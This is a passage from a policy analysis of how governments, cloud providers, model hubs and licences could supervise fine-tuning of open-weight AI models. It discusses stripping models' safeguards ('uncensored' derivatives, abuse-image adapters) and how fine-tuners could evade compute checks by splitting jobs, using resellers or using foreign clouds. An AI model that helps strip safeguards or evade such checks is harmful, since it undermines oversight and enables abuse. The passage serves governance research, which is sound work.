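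The draft did not become a binding rule. The Commerce Department took comments until 29 April 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump signed at the end of his first term, so his administration could still revive them. But in spring 2026 *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in the policy journal Issues, said that cloud providers had no binding obligation to verify their customers or to tell the government about them. It gave the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The university's use of the chips became public only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

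Congress has since concentrated on keeping Chinese customers away from American chips. The Commerce Department has long held that renting out computing power is not an export, so Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote access as well. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise, a trade lawyer at Crowell & Moring. The act would not itself require any checks. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the department would decide later which chips, countries and uses to cover.

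The House and Senate versions differ in which services they cover, and this affects fine-tuning. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says that the Senate text covers only the rental of basic infrastructure. It would apply to a Chinese company that rented bare machines to train a model, but not if the company trained on a managed platform that ran the machines for it. IAPS proposes adding managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model, which would include services like Tinker. The House text is broader still and appears to cover finished software, which could include access to the models themselves.

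At the end of July the Senate version was still waiting for a vote, and Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. In June FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, had published a coalition letter asking Congress to include it in that bill and to require American providers to run know-your-customer checks. On 7 December IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quoted Senator Jim Banks as saying that export-control legislation from several colleagues was "baked into" the Senate's defence bill. One of those colleagues, Dave McCormick, sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, but Banks did not name the act and may have meant other legislation.

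A third measure, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. A Democrat and a Republican introduced it in the House on 26 June 2026. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), it would allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily. Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said it would give companies the legal clarity to do so. This might help a provider that already suspects misuse and worries about breaking its promises to customers. But it gives providers no reason to look for misuse, and one that reported often might lose business to one that never did.

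### Resellers, split jobs and foreign clouds

Many customers rent from resellers, which buy computing time in bulk, so the company that owns the machines may know only the reseller. The 2024 draft would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers and required those resellers to run the same identity checks or lose the business. This is workable for a few large resellers but harder along a chain of small ones, where each company knows only the next.

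Customers could also split a job between providers to stay under a threshold. Heim and colleagues compare this to "structuring", in which money launderers break a large payment into small ones that their bank doesn't have to report. They argue that splitting would be difficult for frontier training, because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times the computing power of the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models use, a developer would have to divide the work among more than ten providers, each with an enormous cluster, and few providers are that large.

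Fine-tuning does not have this protection. If a government set the threshold at 10¹⁸ operations, the owner of the 70-billion-weight model could split the 2.9-hour job into five rentals, each using about 35 minutes of one processor's time, and move the half-trained adapter between providers as a small file. To catch this, providers would have to share records of even their smallest customers with each other. Heim and colleagues say that sharing such records raises problems of commercial secrecy and competition law even for large customers.

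Foreign clouds are also a bigger obstacle to supervising fine-tuning than to supervising frontier training. Heim and colleagues accept that strict rules in one country would send some customers to others, and propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering. The United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that took part. This might work for frontier training, because few places have the necessary clusters. But fine-tuning a mid-sized model takes only one suitable machine, which can be several years old, and a customer could rent it from a provider in any country that stayed out.

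Foreign customers have their own reasons to distrust the checks. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft, under a surveillance law, to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts, and that the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. They suggest that American providers could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government instead of the US government. A European hospital might find this easier to accept, though it would still tell its cloud company more than it does now.

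The Issues article answers the privacy objection by comparing computing providers to banks, which collect customer information and flag suspicious activity. It argues that banks do this without putting everyone's finances under surveillance. The comparison is fair for names and payment details, but workload classification goes further because it infers what customers are doing from processor activity. Heim and colleagues concede that some of this technical information could expose details of a customer's data.

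The bank comparison is a weaker guide to what the checks would catch. A bank can often spot money laundering from the amounts, dates and parties, which it sees in the normal course of business. A compute provider sees who paid and how much computing they used, but whether a fine-tuning run is harmful depends on the training data. Laundering is also only worthwhile with a lot of money, while a fine-tuner can remove a model's safeguards in under a minute. Fine-tuners can also avoid the checks by using their own graphics cards, which are far easier to acquire than a bank.

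### Whom the checks would reach

The checks are suited to fine-tuners who rent cloud machines in a cooperating country. They would give the supervisor the customer's name and the amount of computing power used, and the provider could close the account if evidence of misuse came from another source. They would probably be most useful after the fact, if investigators traced a harmful derivative to a rented machine and needed to know who had paid for it. Without identity checks, the provider's records might contain only a false name and a stolen card number. Investigators would still need another way to connect the derivative to the machine, because the provider keeps no copy of what the customer made.

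When people fine-tune a model through a hosted service, the compute provider may be too far removed to check them. If the service rents its processors, their owner sees a single large customer and can't see who uploads the training data. The supervisor would have to place the duty on the fine-tuning service itself, as IAPS's wording for the Remote Access Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to do.

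People who train on their own hardware have no provider to report them. The checks could apply to them only if they rent computing power to fine-tune a model too large for their own machines.

When a fine-tuner is in a country that does not cooperate, a government has to choose between monitoring its use of rented computing power and denying it access. IAPS cites reports that rented chips could increase China's advanced AI computing power by about 60% in 2026, so much Chinese work may be running on machines that American rules could cover. Egan and Heim advised against a blanket ban on such customers. They argued that American companies would lose business and that China would be pushed to develop its own computing power or find access elsewhere. A provider that keeps these customers, they argued, can see how much computing power they use and can cut them off later. The Remote Access Security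 Act would permit either approach, but its sponsors want to restrict Chinese access. If the Commerce Department restricts it, Chinese fine-tuners will lose some computing power, and American providers will no longer see even how many chip-hours they use.

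## Tracing fine-tuned models after they are published

Compute providers don't keep the models their customers fine-tune, but many fine-tuners publish them. Once a fine-tuned model is on a model hub or offered through a public service, a supervisor can examine it without the fine-tuner's help, wherever it was trained. However, tracing only covers models that people publish or offer to others, and by the time a supervisor finds a harmful one, other people may already have downloaded it.

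### What hubs record

Hugging Face displays a "model tree" for each base model. The tree sorts the model's derivatives into fine-tuned versions, adapters, merges (which combine the weights of several models) and quantised copies (which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model runs on a smaller machine). According to *Safety Direction Adapter*, the tree for Alibaba's small Qwen3-1.7B-Base listed 234 fine-tuned versions, 10 adapters, 2 merges and 26 quantised copies on 7 January 2026.

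The tree relies largely on tags that uploaders add themselves. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) used these tags and the models' names to count fine-tuned versions, and warns that inconsistent labels may have hidden some. It found that 52 of 4,121 base models accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned versions. A supervisor could therefore cover most declared fine-tuning by following a few dozen base models, though the list would change with every major release. The whole hub is far larger, with over 1.2 million models, including originals, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025).

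### Text models without safeguards

People who remove a model's safeguards often advertise it, so researchers can find many of these models by searching for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 17,104 text models from Hugging Face, mostly in this way, and mapped which models and datasets came from which others. They then used a classifier that drew on these links to classify models with incomplete descriptions. It labelled 11,598 models uncensored. The researchers tested a sample of 84, which answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for the models labelled censored.

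10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It counts 3,471 original models with safeguards removed and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. GPT-5 sorted the models, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand.

The two totals are almost the same, but they cover different periods and use different definitions. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, with nearly 20 million downloads. Their average of 15,461 downloads per model is therefore a poor measure of demand for models whose safeguards were removed, especially since the ten most downloaded models account for almost half of all downloads. About three-quarters of the models they count are compressed copies. Both studies suggest that Hugging Face has hosted roughly three thousand distinct uncensored models, plus many copies.

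10a Labs found that production rose from about 89 new originals a month before November 2025 to about 338 a month afterwards. By then, a new tool had reduced the work to a single command. Meta's Llama was the most common Western base and Qwen the most common Chinese one. Some 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer. Dombrowski and colleagues found that models this small have less dangerous capability to expose. The raw count therefore probably overstates the danger.

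### Image models of real people and children

The best-documented harm comes from modified image generators, the main tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Most are made with LoRA adapters, which enable an existing generator to produce a particular face, body or style.

Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub for image models, with a total of 14.9 million downloads by the end of 2024. Four-fifths were LoRA adapters. Of the about 2,000 models of identifiable people they examined more closely on Civitai and Hugging Face, 96% depicted women. Some of the people were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Someone can make such an adapter with as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

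Customers also commission this work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of real people, including explicit ones, which Civitai's rules prohibited.

In *Monet*, a wider survey of eight hubs up to May 2026, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that the hubs' own policies prohibit or restrict, counting each version and copy separately. They classified 1,105 under minors in sexual contexts and 935 under likenesses of real people. The second figure is far below Hawkins and colleagues' count, probably because Civitai had banned models of real people by then and because Wang and colleagues searched by keyword instead of collecting everything under one tag.

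### Testing where a model came from

Someone who uploads a fine-tuned model can omit the name of the model it was fine-tuned from, or give a false one. A supervisor then needs a way to test where the model came from. The options depend on whether the supervisor has the weights and whether the original developer prepared its model for such tests in advance.

| Method | What the supervisor needs | Preparation before release? |
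|---|---|---|
| Comparing weights | Both models' weights | No |
| Independence test | Both models' weights | No |
| Planted fingerprint | Answers to secret questions, or the weights | Yes |
| Output watermark | Enough of the model's output, and the detection key | Yes |

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a supervisor can trace a model by measuring the distance between its weights and those of the suspected original. But there is no natural cut-off between "related" and "unrelated", so the distance alone does not give an error rate. An adapter published on its own is easier to trace, because it is useless without the model it was made for.

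Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, supply one. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary: swapping two units along with their connections leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If two developers train models separately from different random starting weights, unit 5 in one model has no special resemblance to unit 5 in the other. In a fine-tuned copy, it still does. The test shuffles the first model's units *T* times and compares each shuffled version with the second model. With $s_0$ for the similarity in the original order and $s_t$ for the similarity after shuffle *t*, the result, ignoring ties, is

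$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s_0\}}{T+1}$$

For unrelated models the original order is just one more shuffle, so *p* falls to 0.01 or below only about 1% of the time. That is the false-alarm rate, and the supervisor can choose it. A very strict threshold would take millions of shuffles, so the researchers also use a shortcut. They pair each of the first model's *h* units with a similar one in the second and check whether the pairs follow the original order:

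$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{h} (\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

Here π(*i*) is the position of unit *i*'s partner. If five units have partners in positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, ρ is 0.9. For unrelated models ρ is close to zero, and with thousands of units even a modest correlation is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the derivatives had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, so a typical fine-tuning run should not hide which model a derivative came from.

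The exact false-alarm rate holds only if the two models share a design and nobody has disguised the derivative. A second test, which matches units by their activity when both models process the same inputs, requires neither condition. Its results for 141 unrelated pairs were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be. The results were almost zero for every related pair tested, even after the researchers retrained whole layers from scratch. Neither test covers a model trained only on another model's answers, which counts as independent.

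Testing one pair of models takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping a hub like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and potentially thousands of new models arrive each day. They add that existing methods for inferring parentage mostly assume a single parent, so they don't handle merged models. A supervisor could reduce the work by comparing uploads only with the most popular base models. With 52 base models and 5,000 uploads a day, it would need 260,000 comparisons a day.

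Knowing which model a derivative came from also doesn't show whether the safeguards are still there. Someone has to run the derivative to find out. Lin and colleagues considered this infeasible for the 700,000 models on Hugging Face in mid-2024, because installing each one takes at least ten minutes. That adds up to 13 years on one machine, but only about seven weeks on 100. Although large models would take longer, a funded supervisor could probably test at least the popular derivatives.

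### Fingerprints and watermarks

A planted fingerprint is a mark that the original developer puts into a model before release. The developer can train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question, or add a faint pattern across the weights. The secret question is useful when a derivative can only be used through a website, because the supervisor only has to ask it.

An output watermark marks what the model produces. In a common scheme for text, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the scheme slightly raises the probability of tokens in one half. In ordinary text, about 50% of tokens fall in the favored half. The probability of finding at least 130 favored tokens in a 200-token passage by chance is less than one in 10,000. For at least 13 out of 20, it is about 13%, so a short message provides only weak evidence. A positive result would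 indicate that the text came from the marked model or one of its descendants, but would not identify the person who fine-tuned it.

Some schemes add the watermark through the software that runs the model, which users of an open-weight model control. Others train it into the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary fine-tuning or compression. Some fingerprints hidden in the weights last much longer. Casper and colleagues give no error rates for either method, and note that the field has no standard benchmark for how well they survive realistic combinations of changes.

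Few developers seem to use these methods. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any method for tracing derivatives in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight text models released in 2025 and several image and video generators, though the developers may have used one without saying so. Tse and colleagues accept that such marks can be defeated with effort but think they make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards. Even if every developer started now, the marks would not help with models already released. A supervisor therefore has a strong reason to begin with the independence tests, which would help with those models.

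Derivative models behind public services are harder to trace because outsiders can't compare the weights. Lin and colleagues found 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored text generation. They identified the models behind 65 of them, about a third, by reading settings pages and users' discussions and by watching network traffic, without relying on marks planted in the models. Of those 65 sites, 52 used open uncensored models. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had renamed its models, but its users had discussed the real ones on Discord.

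### Labels, gates and removal

A hub that learns of a harmful derivative can label it, restrict who may download it or take it down. A label warns users but doesn't stop anyone from downloading the model. Restricting downloads to approved users at least creates a record of who received it. Tse and colleagues see identity checks by hubs as one of the main controls left after release. Hubs could also pass on the original developer's conditions of use, which often disappear when someone uploads a derivative.

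Hugging Face's content policy prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people shown. But according to Lin and colleagues, the company acts against uncensored text models only after users report them. Only 16.5% of the uncensored models in their study carried the company's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label.

Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned models of real people, citing payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Users organised to save the models before Civitai removed them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a larger hub. They were still there more than a week after that report, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

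Other copies went to less cooperative sites. Wang and colleagues describe an archive site with no content policy, where 12% of the harmful models listed had already been banned from their original hub. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied sexual image models shared on the forum 4chan, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63% had been deleted from their original hub at least once and could still be downloaded. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that sharing of such tools on 4chan rose briefly two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests that users may have moved there.

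Removal may still have some effect. The 5,000 models that reappeared on Hugging Face equal about 15% of the celebrity models Hawkins and colleagues counted on Civitai, so many of the rest may have become harder to find. The archive that Wang and colleagues describe stores links to files on other sites, not the files themselves. If hubs shared their findings and those sites removed the files, the links would stop working.

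Screening uploads is better than trying to trace copies after publication. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for photorealistic depictions of minors. A supervisor could require every large hub to screen uploads in this way, and could report uploaders to the police where the law covers these tools, as in the UK.

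The weak point in the supply of text models is the people who compress and republish other people's work. 10a Labs found that three accounts had produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs says that downstream copies of its models persist. A hub can recognise an exact copy of a banned file by its hash, but compression changes the file, so the hub would need a test of whether one model was derived from the other. Ollama, a program for running models at home, also has its own model library, and 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications it identified as using uncensored models mention Ollama. A supervisor would therefore need Ollama's cooperation as well as Hugging Face's.

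### Which fine-tuners it reaches

Tracing can work for all four kinds of fine-tuner if they publish the model or offer it to others. It adds least for hosted fine-tuning, because the service already has the data and the customer's name, but it can show what happened to the weights after the customer downloaded them. If someone trained on rented machines, the hub's account records might lead to a compute provider that knows who paid.

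Someone who fine-tunes a model on their own hardware leaves no such trail, so a published derivative may be the first sign that any fine-tuning took place. If they keep the model private, a supervisor has nothing to examine. Hugging Face can remove a model even if its fine-tuner is in a country that does not cooperate, but a hub in that country can keep offering it.

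## Licence conditions and the record of software licensing

Tracing a derivative to its base model gives a supervisor no power over the person who made the derivative. The licence, in which the original developer sets out what others may do with the weights, could provide that power. A developer could let anyone use the model on the condition that an independent body may check how they fine-tune it. Software companies and volunteers have enforced licences for decades, and their successes and failures are a good guide to how such a condition would work.

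### A licence written for supervision

The licence would forbid certain uses, such as writing malware, and certain changes, such as training the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Anyone who passed on the model or a derivative would have to attach the same terms. Fine-tuners would register each derivative with the supervisor, giving a contact address, the name of the base model and a hash of the new weights. The supervisor could inspect the training data and records on, say, 30 days' notice. A fine-tuner who refused would lose the right to use the model and have to delete it.

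If a hospital trains on its own hardware, these licence terms would give a supervisor access that no compute provider could offer. An inspector could compare the registered hash with the file on the hospital's server, test the model and replay part of the training log. The scheme needs no new chips or laws, and the developer has to write little more than a page of text. But nothing in the weights stops someone from breaking the terms, so the scheme works only on people who expect consequences if they do.

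### What current licences provide

The table compares three licences. The first is Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The second is the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which the research collaboration BigScience first wrote for its language model BLOOM and then adapted for general use as OpenRAIL-M. The third is Apache 2.0, an ordinary software licence that many developers also use for models.

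| | Llama 4 | BigScience's RAIL licences | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | A separate policy that forms part of the licence | A list attached to the licence | None |
| Duties when passing on a derivative | Include the licence; start the model's name with "Llama" | Include the limits on use as an "enforceable provision" | Include the licence and mark changed files |
| Registration of derivatives | None | None | None |
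| Right to inspect fine-tuning | None | None | None |
| Ending the permission | Meta may terminate after any breach, and the user must then delete the model | The licensor may restrict use that breaks the terms | The copyright grant is irrevocable |

None of these licences gives the original developer, let alone a third party, a right to inspect fine-tuning. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) has almost the same clauses as its successor.

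Meta's terms do restrict fine-tuning itself. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) forbids users to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". Someone who fine-tunes Llama 4 to answer requests it would have refused therefore breaks the policy, whatever they do with the result. Meta relies on other people to notice violations and gives an email address for reporting them.

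The naming rule could also help with tracing. It applies even to models trained on Llama's answers rather than built from its weights, a connection that comparing weights can't reveal. But it covers only distributed models. Meta comes closest to registration in a clause that requires companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to request a separate licence. A developer could use a similar clause to make fine-tuners identify themselves, but Meta's applies only to a handful of very large companies.

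The RAIL licences focus on passing the restrictions to the next user. BigCode, a related project for code-writing models, lets distributors use any kind of agreement that includes its restrictions or similar ones with the same purpose. The blog post *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) finds that BigScience's wording requires distributors to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it isn't clear who could. In its first RAIL licence, BigScience also reserved the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It cannot do either to a file on somebody else's disk. The clause would matter only for a locked model that needed a key from a server.

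Apache 2.0 sets no limits on use, and a developer may not be able to add any in a separate document. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the licence rules out such additions because it grants broad rights and lists all of its conditions. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but still publishes a usage policy for Qwen.

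Chae and colleagues also checked the licences and descriptions of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 425 named a licence, and 307 had a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. Only 106 had a use policy. This count excludes Qwen's policy because neither the descriptions nor the licences of Qwen's models mention it.

Meta has since used a permissive licence too, releasing the 30-billion-weight model Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 in August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), called this an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. A developer that wanted inspection rights would be asking far more of users than Meta did with Llama, and those users could instead choose models with almost no licence conditions.

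### Whether anyone owns the weights

If copyright protects a model's weights, nobody may copy or adapt them without permission, which the licence grants. Anyone who goes beyond that permission infringes copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, people need no permission to copy them, and the licence is just a contract that binds only the people who accept it.

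No court has settled whether copyright protects model weights. Chae and colleagues think protection is unlikely, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, the design and the training settings, much as a photographer chooses the scene and the lens, but those choices affect any particular weight only very indirectly. An American developer would also need to apply to register its copyright before it could sue in the United States, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that has no human author. Trade secret law can protect the weights of a closed model, but not weights the developer has published.

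A developer that has to rely on contract must show that the user agreed. Meta can do this fairly easily for people who download Llama from it, because they have to accept the licence first. Under the licence, anyone who uses or distributes Llama also counts as having agreed, even without clicking to accept. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a user never had to accept and may not have noticed. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), one of the cases they cite, an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms that the bookseller had put behind a link at the bottom of its web pages. A use policy that appears only on the developer's website is as hard to enforce, or harder.

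### Conditions and promises

Even if copyright covers weights, a developer can't use it to enforce every licence term. American courts distinguish between a condition, which limits the permission the licence gives, and a promise, which is only a duty under the contract. Suppose a licence lets people copy a model provided that they keep a notice with it. Someone who deletes the notice and shares the model has no permission to copy, so the owner can sue for infringement and ask for an order to stop. If a user instead promises to send the developer a yearly report and doesn't, the user still has permission, and the developer can usually claim only the money it lost because of the missing report, which may be nothing if the model is free.

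The leading case on free software is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen ran a project that published code for controlling model railways. Its licence let anyone copy and change the code, provided that they credited the authors and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without doing either. The trial court treated the terms as promises, but the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions. It also rejected the idea that authors who charge nothing have no economic interest to protect. Katzer settled in 2010 and agreed to pay $100,000.

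*MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) limited what a copyright owner can make a condition of a licence. MDY sold a program that automatically played Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard argued that players who ran the program broke the game's terms of use and so infringed its copyright. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or adapting the work. Otherwise, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement. Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law against getting around technical protections.

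On this test, many rules in model licences are probably promises, not conditions. A ban on generating spam has little to do with copyright, because generating spam involves no more copying than generating poems. A ban on removing safeguards is more likely to be a condition, because fine-tuning makes an altered copy of the weights. A duty to admit an inspector looks like a promise. A developer might be able to make it a condition by allowing only people who have registered and accept inspection to fine-tune the model, but no court has tested such a clause.

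Meta's use policy for Llama 4 begins its list of banned uses with "You agree you will not use", which is the language of a promise. But the same policy gives people and companies based in the European Union no rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. That restriction limits the permission itself, so it is much easier to enforce through copyright than a promise.

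Courts in other countries may be stricter with users. In 2023, a court in Milan ruled that a company had retroactively lost its open-source licence by ignoring the terms, which made its past sales infringement (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Trust the Label*).

### When the copy changes hands

Suppose a developer publishes a model under terms that forbid removing safeguards. A hobbyist fine-tunes it to write stories and publishes the result without including the licence. A stranger downloads the story-writing model and removes its remaining safeguards.

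The developer has a claim against the hobbyist, who accepted the licence and failed to pass it on. Its claim against the stranger depends on whether copyright covers the weights. If it does, the hobbyist could not give away more permission than the developer had granted, so the stranger has infringed even without knowing about the terms. If it doesn't, the developer has no claim, because the stranger made no agreement with it. The stranger is the person a supervisor cares about, and the law is least settled for people in that position.

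A developer with a good claim still has to find someone to sue. Disputes under the Llama 4 licence go to the courts of California. A judge there can order a person to delete a model, but nobody can check an anonymous uploader's disk, and a foreign court may not enforce the order.

When defendants don't appear in court, copyright owners have gone after the services those defendants need. According to Law360's *Book Publishers Win $19.5M Default Judgment Against WeLib*, a federal judge in Manhattan ordered WeLib, a website that shared pirated books and did not defend itself, to pay 13 publishers $19.5 million. The judge also told hosting companies and internet providers to disable the site's web addresses. A developer might get a similar order against a site that distributes stripped models, but it may find it harder to prove copyright in a model than publishers do in their books, and the file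 could soon reappear at another address. The US Supreme Court also limited internet providers' liability for customers' infringement in 2026, according to Law360's *The Biggest Copyright Rulings Of 2026* (2026), so providers now have less reason to act without an order.

A takedown notice is cheaper than a lawsuit. Under American law, a website that hosts other people's files can avoid paying damages if it removes infringing files promptly after the copyright owner notifies it. In March 2023, after the weights of the first Llama model leaked, Meta sent GitHub such a notice about a tool for downloading the weights. GitHub removed the tool, but copies of the weights continued to circulate. An independent supervisor couldn't send these notices on its own authority, because only the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner may do so.

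### How far the terms travel

People can follow a licence only if they know about it, and recent audits suggest that terms get lost very quickly as models move from one user to the next.

The study closest to fine-tuning is *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a snapshot of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and mapped about a million links between a model and another made from it. They then traced 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with ethical restrictions on use, for up to ten steps. A rule-based program checked whether each descendant's public licence information still included a restriction. In a hand-labelled sample, the program found 91% of the restricted models, and 96% of the models it flagged were restricted.

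The share of descendants with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps. With *h* for the number of steps from the original, the fitted curve is

$$R(h) \propto 2^{-h/1.31}$$

so each step leaves about 59% of the share before it, and three steps leave about a fifth.

Xu and colleagues also estimated how often an auditor could tell from public evidence whether any restriction applied. This was possible for 38% of models one step from the original, about half at some of the next few steps, and 9% at seven steps. They call the step at which the share drops below 20%, here the seventh, the "governance horizon". The term makes the problem sound more distant than it is, because an auditor would already fail for 62% of models one step from the original.

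Makers of merged models dropped licence restrictions slightly more often when the parents were a mix of restricted and unrestricted models. They gave these models a permissive licence 6.6% of the time, compared with 4.5% when all the parents with known terms were restricted. Differences in the models' ages may explain part of this gap.

Licence restrictions persist longer in ordinary software than in AI models. For comparison, Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, the main public library of Python software, starting from packages under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL requires anyone who distributes the software to offer its source code, the human-readable version of the program, on the same terms. Restrictions had a half-life of 6.74 steps, although the curve fitted the data poorly and the researchers measured restrictiveness differently for software. Restrictions probably last longer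 in software because each package has a machine-readable list of the packages it needs, while a fine-tuned model absorbs its parent's weights without keeping such a list.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub, and compared the licence labels at each stage. Labels for licences written for machine learning, such as Llama's and OpenRAIL, were kept in only 4.2% of the transitions from model to application. StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, has such a licence, and 314 of the 321 labelled applications that use it dropped the label. Permissive labels were kept through the whole chain 95.1% of the time.

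The 4.2% figure doesn't mean that 96% of developers broke a licence, because an application can download StarCoder when it runs instead of containing the weights, and its developer may then properly put a permissive label on their own code. Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measured labels, not legal status. Their sample also includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even so, someone who reads only the application's label can't tell that the licence for the model it uses bans certain uses.

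Developers often fail to meet even the terms of permissive licences, which require little more than keeping the licence text and copyright notice with each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), an earlier audit by much the same team, covered 124,278 chains, of which 28,724 had permissive labels throughout. Scans of the files in those 28,724 chains showed that 95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Where a model did have the text and a notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Earlier work cited in the paper found incomplete licence information in 7% to 15% of the packages in three large software libraries, so losses on this scale are not inevitable.

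Model hubs could improve licensing by requiring uploaders to declare a licence. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, this rule helped even with moderate enforcement. A rule that copied the parent model's licence to any derivative without one helped only when enforcement was nearly complete, because some families of models have no original licence to copy. A supervisor who wanted to rely on licences should therefore probably start by asking hubs to require a declaration at upload.

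### Volunteers and the GPL

The GPL is the best evidence that people with little money can enforce a free licence. Electronics companies have often put Linux and other GPL software into routers and televisions without offering the source code. From 2004 the German programmer Harald Welte, who had written part of Linux, won court orders against several of them and settled with many more. In the United States, developers of BusyBox, a set of small programs common in household devices, sued 14 companies in 2009. When one of them, Westinghouse Digital, stopped defending itself, the judge awarded damages and ordered it to hand over its infringing televisions.

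Welte and the BusyBox developers could buy the product in a shop, inspect its software and read the manufacturer's name on the box. The manufacturers had stock that a court could seize and retailers who didn't want trouble. A company that sells a medical assistant built on Llama is in much the same position, but somebody who posts a stripped model under a false name has no stock to seize and no retailers.

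The people who enforced software licences also owned some of the code. When the Linux developer Christoph Hellwig sued the software company VMware in Germany, he lost because he hadn't shown which of his contributions VMware had used. An independent supervisor would have written no part of the model, so it would need either the developer's authority or its own right to enforce the licence.

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), an American non-profit, is trying to establish such a right in court. It bought a Vizio television in 2018, asked for the source code of the GPL software inside, and sued in 2021 because it considered Vizio's answers inadequate. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases on this version of the GPL. SFC is suing as a customer. It argues that it is a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone whom a contract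 between others was meant to benefit. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* gives the example of a mother who can sue a baker for failing to deliver a cake that her child bought for her.

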